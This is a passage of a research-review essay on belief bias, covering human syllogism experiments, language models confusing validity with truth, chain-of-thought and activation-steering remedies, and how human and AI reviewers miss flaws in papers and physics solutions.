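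The formula comes from research on software reliability. Engineers hoped that if several teams wrote the same program independently, the versions would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that if some inputs are harder than others for every team, the versions will fail together more often than they would by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended this to teams that use different methods. In their model, the covariance can be negative, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. When it is negative, two versions fail together less often than they would by chance.

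The table applies the formula to different second reviewers, with the same model as the first reviewer. The last column shows how many arguments would pass both reviews if the second reviewer had the same average pass rate but believability made no difference.

| Second reviewer | Passes believable | Passes unbelievable | Get past both | Without shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, Experiment 1 | 92% | 8% | 15.0 | 8.6 |
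| Person, Experiment 2 | 66% | 13% | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| Person, Experiment 3 | 67% | 6% | 10.9 | 6.3 |
| Another model with the same rates | 32.5% | 2% | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Imaginary person with the opposite bias | 8% | 92% | 2.2 | 8.6 |

The larger 1983 experiments give a less extreme result than Experiment 1, but a shared bias still lets through about 60% to 75% more bad arguments than the average pass rates suggest. The second model lets through fewer bad arguments than any of the people from 1983 because it makes fewer mistakes. But 5.3 is probably too low for two similar models, since they are also likely to fail on the same arguments within each group. The imaginary person is no more accurate on average than the students in Experiment 1, but would catch most of the model's mistakes because this person looks for errors in different places than the model does.

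These pass rates come from different sets of arguments. The calculation also treats all the arguments in each half as equally hard. If people and models tend to fail on the same arguments, as Lampinen and colleagues found for syllogisms, both reviewers could accept more than 15, up to the 17 that the model accepts. To measure the real number, researchers would have to give both reviewers the same invalid arguments and count how many both accept.

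## Whether explicit reasoning removes the bias from language models

Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the first reviewer in the calculation of how many invalid arguments get past two reviewers. There, it answered "valid" or "invalid" straight away. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested it with a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Its content-effect score fell from 0.348 to 0.096, and the score of a newer model, Qwen3-14B, fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

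### Answers with and without a chain of thought

Bertolazzi and colleagues kept 30% of their 1,280 syllogisms for testing. They told the models to reply only with "valid" or "invalid" in one prompt, and to think step by step first in the other. The table gives the share of correct answers from the paper's full results, where the chain-of-thought scores differ slightly from those in the main text.

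| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100% | 61% | 68% | 98% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 99% | 93% | 87% | 100% | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97% | 61% | 91% | 97% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 0.017 |

Judging by the percentages, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 39 of the 120 invalid arguments with believable conclusions when it answered directly, and 16 when it used a chain of thought. Of the 102 invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, it accepted two and then none. The chain of thought thus prevented most of the mistakes, but every invalid argument the model still accepted had a believable conclusion. If a person with the acceptance rates from Experiment 1 in 1983 checked the model's work, they would catch hardly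 any of the invalid arguments it missed, with or without the chain of thought. But because the model would miss fewer with it, about 6 in 100 invalid arguments would get past both of them instead of 15.

The full results cover ten models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. Their average content-effect score fell from 0.23 when they answered directly to 0.05 with a chain of thought. The share of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions that they wrongly rejected fell from 36% to 8%, and the share of invalid arguments with believable conclusions that they wrongly accepted fell from 20% to 8%. Accepting such invalid arguments was the most common mistake in the older models that Lampinen and colleagues tested, but these newer models more often rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions when they answered directly.

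Qwen3-32B was an exception because it had little bias to remove. Its score was 0.063 without a chain of thought and 0.064 with one. Even when asked to reason, two of the smallest models mostly answered directly under some wordings of the prompt. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, still had an average score of 0.23 across three wordings.

According to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), chains of thought often contain the same belief bias as direct answers. The paper describes a model that wrote apparently logical steps and then accepted an invalid syllogism because it treated what is true of birds and cows as if it followed from the premises. This is compatible with the finding that chains of thought can make mistakes much rarer, because the remaining mistakes can still follow belief, as they did in Qwen2.5-32B. Anyone who reads only the failures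 will then see the bias every time. But in the study by Joishy and colleagues, models that wrote out their reasoning were still 14 percentage points less accurate when the content contradicted common knowledge, so the improvement is not the same for all models and problems.

### How a model mixes up "valid" and "true"

The confusion between validity and truth shows up in a model's *activations*, which are the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far in each of its layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured it as follows:

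1. They gave a model arguments to judge and recorded its activations just before it gave each answer.
2. They averaged the activations for the arguments it called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction that leads from "invalid" to "valid".
3. They repeated this with single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", that the model had to call true or false. This gave a direction from "false" to "true".

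They sorted the arguments and statements by the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, to learn what the model treats as valid or true.

The researchers compared the two directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between the "valid" and "true" directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. As a control, the researchers also found directions for whether a request is harmful and whether one category is broader than another. The similarity between these directions and the "valid" direction was between −0.17 and 0.13. So the fact that "valid" and "true" both come from questions with two possible answers does not by itself explain their similarity.

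A made-up example with only two activations shows why the similarity matters. Suppose the average invalid argument is at (0, 0) and the average valid one is at (3, 4), while going from "false" to "true" means adding (5, 0). Both changes have a length of 5, so:

> cosine similarity = (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6

Adding the false-to-true change to the average invalid argument moves it 60% of the way towards the average valid one, measured along the line between them. If the model answers "valid" for anything past the halfway point, its answer changes from "invalid" to "valid".

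Real models have thousands of activations and further layers that process them, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found the same effect. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where a change taken from one task flipped most of the answers on the other.

Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the researchers found that the content-effect score was 0.056 higher for every extra 0.1 of similarity (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10). At the same similarity, the score was 0.19 higher for direct answers than with a chain of thought. For example, at a similarity of 0.55, their equation predicts a score of about 0.23 for direct answers and 0.05 with a chain of thought. The strength of the relationship is uncertain because the interval is wide and the 57 combinations came from only ten models.

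The similarity did not differ reliably between the two kinds of prompt. A chain of thought therefore removed most of the bias from the models' answers, but it did not clearly separate "valid" from "true" inside the models.

Bertolazzi and colleagues leave open why this happens, but their plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations suggest a reason. When the model answered directly, many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". When it used a chain of thought, the arguments formed tight groups far from the boundary. A believable conclusion can push an argument across the boundary only if the argument is already close to it. If this is the explanation, the bias should return whenever a model's reasoning leaves an argument near the boundary.

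### A small model's reasoning circuit

The directions show what a model's judgements have in common, but not how it works out a conclusion. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, which is tiny by current standards, reaches its conclusions. They prompted it with text such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and checked whether it assigned C a higher probability than B.

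Kim and colleagues traced the answer to a small group of *attention heads*, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They call such a group of components a *circuit*. Some heads repeat the first premise, "all A are B", and so favour the wrong answer. Others detect that B has appeared twice, and one head then makes the model less likely to answer B. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where the model produces it.

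To test the circuit, they replaced the output of its heads with an average, which removed the information specific to each problem. The model did worse, but it did as well as before when they did this to all the other heads instead. So for syllogisms made of letters, the circuit was necessary and sufficient.

When the arguments used words instead of letters, the result depended on whether the premises were true. When they were true (all men are humans, all humans are mortal), the circuit still recovered much of the model's performance. When they were false (all pilots are people, all people are blond), the circuit was still necessary but could not restore the model's performance by itself. Other heads, which carry knowledge about the words, were also affecting the answer. In another test, the researchers changed only the subject, which should make no difference to whether the answer is B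 or C. This had almost no effect on average with letters, but a large effect with words.

The study supports the idea that models have some mechanism for logic and that their knowledge of the world interferes with it. It doesn't show how they judge validity, because every problem had a valid conclusion and the model only had to complete it. A model that just dropped the term shared by both premises would also complete "all A are B, all C are B, therefore all A are" with C, which is invalid. Kim and colleagues tried 15 forms of syllogism, and the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for only five of them. GPT-2 Medium did poorly on many of the others.

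### Changing the activations

If the bias comes from confusing "valid" with "true", it might be possible to remove it without a chain of thought. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over all the validity questions and subtracted the average over all the true-or-false questions. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations while the model judged validity, to push it away from judging whether the conclusion is true.

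| | Accuracy | Content-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before | 81.6% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after | 82.2% | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 86.5% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 96.7% | 0.043 |

Qwen2.5-32B lost most of its bias but was hardly any more accurate. It still misjudged about 18% of arguments, though belief had less influence on which ones. A chain of thought raised its accuracy to 95%. Qwen3-14B appears to have improved much more, to 96.7%, but the paper's main results give the same accuracy for that model with a chain of thought, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer that gave the best results, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

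Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, based their steering on right and wrong answers instead of on "valid" and "true". They took a model's average activations when it judged syllogisms correctly, subtracted the average when it judged them wrongly, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their measure of content effect also counts any preference for answering "valid" or "invalid", so their scores are not comparable with those above.

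This worked well on some models. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, from 58% to 74% and cut its content effect from 44 points to 6. But no fixed amount of the change helped two of the other models when they had no solved examples to follow. Adding the change generally made models more accurate on valid arguments in one direction and on invalid arguments in the other. A shift in the response threshold would have the same effect, and such a shift can't make a judge better at both kinds of argument.

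Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the direction separately for each argument. They stored a model's activations for 2,400 arguments of known validity, then found the stored activations most similar to those for the new argument. If most of these came from valid arguments, they pushed the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. Its activations evidently held better information about validity than its answers did. However, the method relies heavily on the comparison with stored arguments, so it needs a supply of similar arguments that someone has already marked as valid or invalid, which few reviewers of ordinary work have.

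The correction did not carry over reliably to other tasks. With the change that worked best on syllogisms, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 62% to 52% on a test of deductions from several premises, while two other models improved by 3 or 4 points. A chain of thought is easier to use because it doesn't require access to a model's activations. It also raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy more in the comparison by Bertolazzi and colleagues.

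### Results on newer models

*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) presents 5,000 Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions contradict common beliefs. Its March 2026 version includes OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The models were asked to answer "yes" or "no" but were not forbidden to explain their answers.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning effort | 99.7% |
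| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 99.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 59.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) | 7.2% |

GPT-5-nano's two scores are the clearest evidence that reasoning helps, because only the effort setting changed between them. But Qwen3-32B did equally well with and without its thinking mode, so some models don't need extended reasoning for problems like these.

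Every syllogism in the set is valid, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The scores measure how often models reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions is the more dangerous mistake for a reviewer, and the set doesn't test for it. Nguyen and colleagues describe one low-scoring model as favouring believable conclusions even when they are invalid, but none of the conclusions in their data are invalid.

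The same problem affects their follow-up test of GPT-4o. They took 100 syllogisms that it had got wrong and tried different prompts. It got 87 right when asked for step-by-step reasoning, 76 when the prompt stressed logic and warned of a conflict with belief, 65 when they simply asked more politely, and 5 when they repeated the original prompt. Asking politely doesn't help with logic, so some prompts may have made GPT-4o reason more, or they may just have made it more likely to say "yes". Testing invalid arguments would have helped distinguish these explanations.

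In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, both valid and invalid, and compared accuracy when logic and belief agreed with accuracy when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, at 46.9 points. It was below 2 points for the four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B), which each judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly.

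The study's design partly explains the large gaps. Half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted the conclusions of these as unbelievable. The reported totals imply that 64 of the 82 items on which logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 on which they "conflicted". A model that rejected every argument would therefore be right on 78% of the first group and 26% of the second, and would appear to have a 52-point bias even though it ignored the conclusions.

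The table compares some of the reported gaps with the gap each model would have had if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual overall rates, but believability had no effect on its judgments.

| Model | Reported gap | Gap if belief had no effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 29.8 | −1.8 |
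| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | 10.9 |

Llama 3.2 3B looks extremely biased mainly because it rejected 84% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B appears to lean against believable conclusions only because it accepted most arguments of every kind. Across all 14 models, about 7 of the 10.8 points come from the uneven mix of arguments. The remaining 4 points probably understate the effect of belief, because the arguments with invented words can't show this effect. The near-zero gaps of the best models are more trustworthy, since a model that gets almost everything right has little room for any bias.

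Poddar and colleagues found that a chain-of-thought prompt made no difference to accuracy. But the prompt told the models both to think step by step and to reply with exactly one word, so they had no room to write out their reasoning. This result is therefore weak evidence against the improvement that Bertolazzi and colleagues found.

Some systems avoid the problem by not letting a model judge the argument. When SemEval announced its 2026 competition, the organisers wrote that no solution fully dealt with content effects. One entry, by Fu, He and colleagues (2026), then got a perfect score on the basic English task by rewriting each syllogism in symbols and looking up its form in a table of valid ones.

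### A passing weakness or a hidden one

These results support the view that belief bias is a temporary weakness of less capable models, at least for short syllogisms. The best models that Poddar and colleagues tested had almost no bias, though these were 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. More accurate models also tended to be less biased. If this trend continues, models that review arguments will soon show little of the belief bias that human reviewers do.

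The opposing view is that the bias is still there but harder to see, and will reappear in longer and less formal reasoning. Syllogisms make it easy to avoid because there are only 64 possible pairs of premises, the wording follows a fixed pattern, and the prompt asks whether the conclusion follows. Someone who asks a model to check a report may never mention validity. GPT-4o's results with different prompts show how much the prompt's wording can matter, even when the question is about logic.

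Length alone may not bring the bias back. Joishy and colleagues found that adding steps to an argument did not widen the gap between familiar and counterintuitive content. Informality may matter more, because readers of informal arguments have to supply missing premises and decide how strong the evidence is, and they can't settle the answer by checking a table of valid forms. If a chain of thought works by moving arguments away from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", it should help least with informal arguments.

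*DERELAB* (2026) offers some evidence on less formal reasoning. It tests conclusions that new information can overturn, such as that a bird can fly, and measures whether models keep an earlier belief when the evidence goes against it. This confirmation bias, as the paper calls it, was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. In most models it was larger for rules with exceptions than for simpler problems about what categories have in common. The bias appeared in models that may do well on syllogisms, which supports the opposing view. But Qwen3-32B's thinking mode suppressed it, so explicit reasoning can help outside formal logic too.

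Revising a belief is also a different task from judging an argument. A more direct test would give a reasoning model long, informal arguments that all contain the same flaw, and vary only whether the conclusion looks right. If the model found the flaw equally often in both cases, the bias would be gone for a reviewer's purposes.

A model's bias also depends on how much reasoning effort its user sets, not only on how capable it is. GPT-5-nano got 31% of the valid arguments wrong at minimum effort and 1% at medium effort. Reasoning takes time and costs money, so someone with thousands of documents to check may well use a lower setting.

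### When the person is the weaker reviewer

If models keep improving and people don't, the two will no longer fail on the same arguments. A model could catch invalid arguments that a person would accept because the conclusion is believable. But people also reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so a person with the final say could overrule a model that is right.

Suppose a model and a person independently judge 1,000 arguments, 250 of each of the four types, and an argument passes only if both accept it. The model is as accurate as Qwen3-14B with a chain of thought, and the person accepts arguments at the rates from Experiment 3 in 1983.

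| | Invalid arguments that pass | Valid arguments that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6 | 9 |
| Model, then person | 4 | 146 |

The person correctly rejects two more invalid arguments but wrongly rejects 137 more valid ones, most of the rejected valid arguments having unbelievable conclusions. In the actual test, Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 102 invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Every argument with an unbelievable conclusion that it did accept was therefore valid, and a person who judged one of them invalid would have been wrong.

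A professional reviewer would probably reject fewer valid arguments than the 1983 students did. Rejecting a valid argument may also be sensible if the reviewer objects to a false premise. Rejection is harmful when a sound argument leads to a surprising conclusion, because that is when readers can learn the most from a review.

Reviewers could avoid much of this loss if they had to say what is wrong with an argument, either by naming a premise they think is false or by giving a counterexample. If a reviewer who doubts the conclusion can do neither, the doubt may still be a reason to look for more evidence, but it is not a reason to call the argument invalid.

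## Whether reviewers of real work pass bad arguments with acceptable conclusions

Reviewers of research papers, student work or a language model's answers rarely judge syllogisms, and they may find a conclusion acceptable for reasons other than believing it. Studies of real work often do not separate these reasons.

Suppose a student calculates that a dropped ball takes three seconds to land, but the working contains a mistake. A marker might pass the working because three seconds fits what they know about falling objects, which is belief bias. They might also pass it because the answer sheet gives three seconds (*deference to a given answer*) or because the student is usually right (a *source effect*). An experiment tests belief bias only if it keeps the argument the same and varies how well the conclusion fits what the reviewer already believes.

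### The same methods with different results

The closest tests with human reviewers use research reports with identical methods but different results. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 reviewers for a behavioural psychology journal to assess versions of one manuscript. The results supported the behavioural approach, contradicted it or were mixed, and one group saw no results. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results were supportive and 2.4 when they were contrary. The manuscript also contained an accidental mistake, which about a quarter of reviewers noticed when the results were supportive and about 70% noticed when they were contrary. These figures are rough because each group had only about 15 reviewers. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal's outlook.

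*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) tested advanced science students in one study, and parapsychologists and their critics in the other. In both studies, people rated research reports as better when the findings agreed with their own views. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Koehler also argued that the pattern might be defensible in Bayesian terms. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) found a similar bias among psychologists judging abstracts about astrology.

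A higher rating for the methods doesn't show that a reviewer missed a flaw. In *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) tested more directly whether reviewers miss flaws. They sent a fabricated clinical trial to more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. In one version, one treatment worked better than the other, and in the second version, the treatments worked equally well. Both versions had identical methods sections and the same planted errors.

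| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of planted errors reported | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers in the trial reported about half as many errors when the result was positive. Of the studies of professional reviewers described here, this is the best evidence that an acceptable conclusion helps a flaw get past reviewers. But belief may be only part of what made the positive result more acceptable. Reviewers may also have preferred it because journals tend to publish positive results, or because a treatment that works is more useful to surgeons.

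The number of reported errors also doesn't show that reviewers checked less carefully. A reviewer who has decided to recommend publication may notice an error and leave it out of the report as too minor to mention. The dispute over whether belief affects people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, or only their threshold for accepting them, therefore applies to peer review too. In either case, the editor would receive a favourable report that doesn't mention the error.

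### How much reviewers miss anyway

These differences matter more if reviewers find few errors to begin with. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to one of two kinds of training or to none. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper.

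Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. They found 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third, so they missed at least two-thirds of the major errors each time. The error they found most often was biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that favours one treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

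The obvious explanation for the gap between those groups is that reviewers who find a serious error have a good reason to recommend rejection. Belief bias could also explain it, if liking a paper led reviewers to find fewer faults in it. To separate the two explanations, Schroter and colleagues would have had to vary the papers' results, as Emerson and colleagues did.

Mathematical proofs seem to leave less room for opinion, because a proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates to judge four attempts to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The theorem is true, so even the flawed attempts had an acceptable conclusion. Fewer than half of the students' first judgments were correct, which is no better than guessing. After they went over the proofs again during the interviews,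 about 80% of their judgments were correct. The students could evidently find many of the flaws when they looked harder, but the study included no flawed proofs of a false theorem, so it can't show how much the true conclusion had misled them.

Such a comparison would be hard to make. Every proof of a false theorem contains an error, so a reader who knows the theorem is false can reject the proof without reading it. The 1983 experiments also tested valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. In mathematics, such an argument can exist only if the reader is mistaken about the theorem or disputes the proof's assumptions.

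### Whether expertise protects

Expert reviewers are better at spotting errors, which should reduce the number of bad arguments they pass. But they also know more about which conclusions are true, which gives belief more opportunity to interfere. In Koehler's study with students, those with stronger prior beliefs showed a larger preference for findings that agreed with those beliefs. Experts probably hold strong views about their subject more often than outsiders do.

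The reviewers in the studies by Mahoney and by Emerson and colleagues were experts, yet a manuscript's results still affected how they judged it. Expertise may have made them less biased than laypeople, but neither study had a lay group for comparison.

Training and experience also seem to be poor guides to the quality of a review. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. According to *Peer Review*, a later overview, no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted how well someone reviewed. But the editors had no list of planted errors to check against, so an editor who missed a flaw may have given a high rating to a thorough, fluent review that missed it too.

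Short training courses do little better. The training in the BMJ trial had only a slight effect on error detection. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

Mathematicians judge proofs for a living, so they are a harder test of whether expertise protects against reasoning errors. In the study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, mathematicians and mathematics undergraduates did far better on the abstract Wason selection task than Wason's first students, but they still failed more than half the time. These failures reflect a limit on their reasoning rather than belief bias, and the results suggest that a mathematical education helps but doesn't ensure correct reasoning in an unfamiliar setting.

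Mathematicians also disagree about what counts as a valid proof. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found substantial disagreement among 109 research mathematicians who judged a short argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually still did after hearing another mathematician's objection. Some may have had good reason, because the dispute was partly over how much a proof has to spell out. An expert who passes a doubtful step in real work may just be applying a different standard.

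### Physics solutions with a right answer

A language model reviewing a solution has the same difficulty as the marker with the answer sheet. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked whether knowing the correct answer makes models better at checking the reasoning or only at checking the answer.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions for testing AI. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models debated its location in all 237. The lead author then resolved disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. Of these solutions, 130 had no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained a false step.

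Eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5, then looked for the first false step in each solution. A third of the solutions that one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked were its own. The models did this both with and without seeing the correct answer, and the prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. The table gives their average results. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a reviewer objects to and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Random guessing would average 0.5.

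| What the model reviewers saw | Balanced accuracy | Found the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 20% |
| Whole solution, no answer | 0.637 | 26% |
| Whole solution and correct answer | 0.796 | 38% |

A reviewer that ignored the working and objected only when the final answer was wrong would score 0.888 on these solutions. It would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers and none of the 24 with hidden errors. The model reviewers' large apparent improvement when given the correct answer therefore may not mean that they judge reasoning better.

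The improvement came almost entirely from solutions with wrong answers, where the models' objection rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step, the rate fell by 8.3 points (95% interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0). These results give no evidence that the answer helped the models find such steps, but the sample is too small to show that it made them worse. The reported averages imply that the objection rate rose from about 65% to about 95% on solutions with wrong answers and fell from about 52% to about 44% on those with right answers but false steps.

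Among solutions with the right answer, balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597. The models passed more sound solutions but also more solutions with hidden errors. A higher threshold for objecting would have the same effect.

A reviewer can reasonably be less suspicious of a solution with a right answer, because only 24 of the 154 such solutions (about 16%) contained a false step, while every solution with a wrong answer did. But the models had been asked to look for false steps regardless of the answer, and someone relying on them to check the reasoning would want to know about those 24 solutions.

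Most of the hidden errors were also fairly harmless. Eight were in lines of thought that the solution later corrected or dropped, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues judged that only two solutions lacked a proper argument for their answer. One of these correctly concluded that fitting a mute to a violin bridge lowers a certain resonance frequency, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The other 22 solutions contained false statements, but their answers didn't depend on them. The study therefore provides much less evidence about arguments that fail to support their conclusions than 24 such cases would.

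The labels for these cases are also uncertain. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. Across the whole set, the physicists and the AI debate agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51% of the time.

### Swapping the answer

In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on those 24 cases, Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the models that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were correct. They changed nothing else in the prompt. The share of solutions the models objected to was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer (95% interval 60.2 to 71.1), and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer.

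Seeing the false answer made models overlook errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a model had identified the exact false step without seeing any answer. Models passed the solution in 98 of these cases when they saw the false answer, but in only 2 when they saw the true one.

The models also objected to sound solutions more often when the researchers told them that a wrong answer was the correct one. Across 50 such solutions, the share they objected to rose by 58 percentage points. Of the new objections, 83% were to a step in the middle of the working and not to the final answer. To a reader, these would look like specific criticisms of the reasoning, although the steps were sound.

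Stronger models were no less susceptible. Fable 5 objected to 83% of the 82 flawed solutions when it was given no reference answer, but to only 19% when it was given a false one that matched the solution's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's objection rate fell from 84% to 27%. This could also happen in ordinary use, because official answers are sometimes wrong. The researchers closely examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

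In another condition, models gave their verdict first, then saw the correct answer and could change the verdict. They changed their minds about 94% of the solutions with wrong answers that they had passed, but only 18% of those with hidden errors. Compared with models that reconsidered without seeing an answer, they also withdrew an extra 41% of their mistaken objections to sound solutions and an extra 19% of their correct objections to solutions with hidden errors.

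The models that saw one step at a time could not be influenced by the final answer until they reached it, yet they did slightly worse than those that saw the whole solution. Models may need the conclusion to judge the reasoning, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that these models also had to judge each step without knowing what came next, and that one false alarm counted as an objection to the whole solution. Weak models raised many false alarms. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, objected to about 82% of the sound solutions.

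In every condition that supplied an answer, the conclusion was acceptable because it matched that answer, not because the model already believed it. These experiments therefore show deference to a given answer. This resembles belief bias, because the same reasoning gets a different verdict when its conclusion becomes acceptable, but a model could have either one without the other.

The condition without an answer comes a little closer. There, the models caught about 65% of the solutions with wrong answers and about 52% of those with right answers but false steps. Some of the right answers may have seemed plausible and led the models to check less thoroughly for mistakes. But the false steps behind right answers were mostly minor, and minor errors are easier to miss whatever the answer.

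### Models as reviewers of research papers

Models miss many errors even when nothing encourages them to accept the conclusion. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 200 solutions to advanced competition mathematics problems. People had marked every faulty step in the solutions. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, found 62.5% of the faulty steps, and GPT-5.4 found roughly 80%.

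Research papers are less formal, and the systems that review them have done much worse. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a language model to damage the reasoning in 133 AI papers accepted at conferences. Some edits changed a result but kept the conclusion that depended on it. Others added an unsupported claim to a conclusion or overstated the main finding. In one case, "outperforms text-only baselines and prior speech LLM methods" became "outperforms all existing models".

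The researchers made 391 versions of the papers with damaged reasoning and compared their reviews with those of the originals. They also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as different spelling or layout. They expected the damaged papers to receive lower scores, fewer positive comments and more criticism of the reasoning. None of the 12 automatic reviewers reacted significantly more strongly to damaged reasoning than to harmless changes on any of these measures.

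An artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw produced clear differences, so the method could detect a good review. But most of the models were small or already old at the time, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and human checkers thought about 10% of the edits had not damaged the paper. The measures could also miss cases where a reviewer mentioned a flaw briefly without changing the overall tone of its report.

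Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) avoided that last problem in *ProReviewer* by counting how often reviews mentioned the planted error. They used 115 papers from the same collection, with one error in each. ProReviewer is an automatic reviewer that keeps a running list of a paper's claims and checks them against the evidence it finds later.

| Automatic reviewer | Planted errors mentioned |
|---|---|
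| ProReviewer | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 21% |
| TreeReview | 19% |
| ReviewRL | 17% |
| AgentReview | 15% |
| DeepReview | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 2% |

Even the best system found only just over a quarter of the errors. That is close to the 29% that the BMJ reviewers found in their first paper, but the rates aren't comparable, because each BMJ paper contained nine major errors in medical research and each of these papers contained one in AI research. ProReviewer used a model with 8 billion parameters, while AI-Scientist-v2, TreeReview and AgentReview used one about 50 times larger, so newer and larger models might find more errors with ProReviewer's method.

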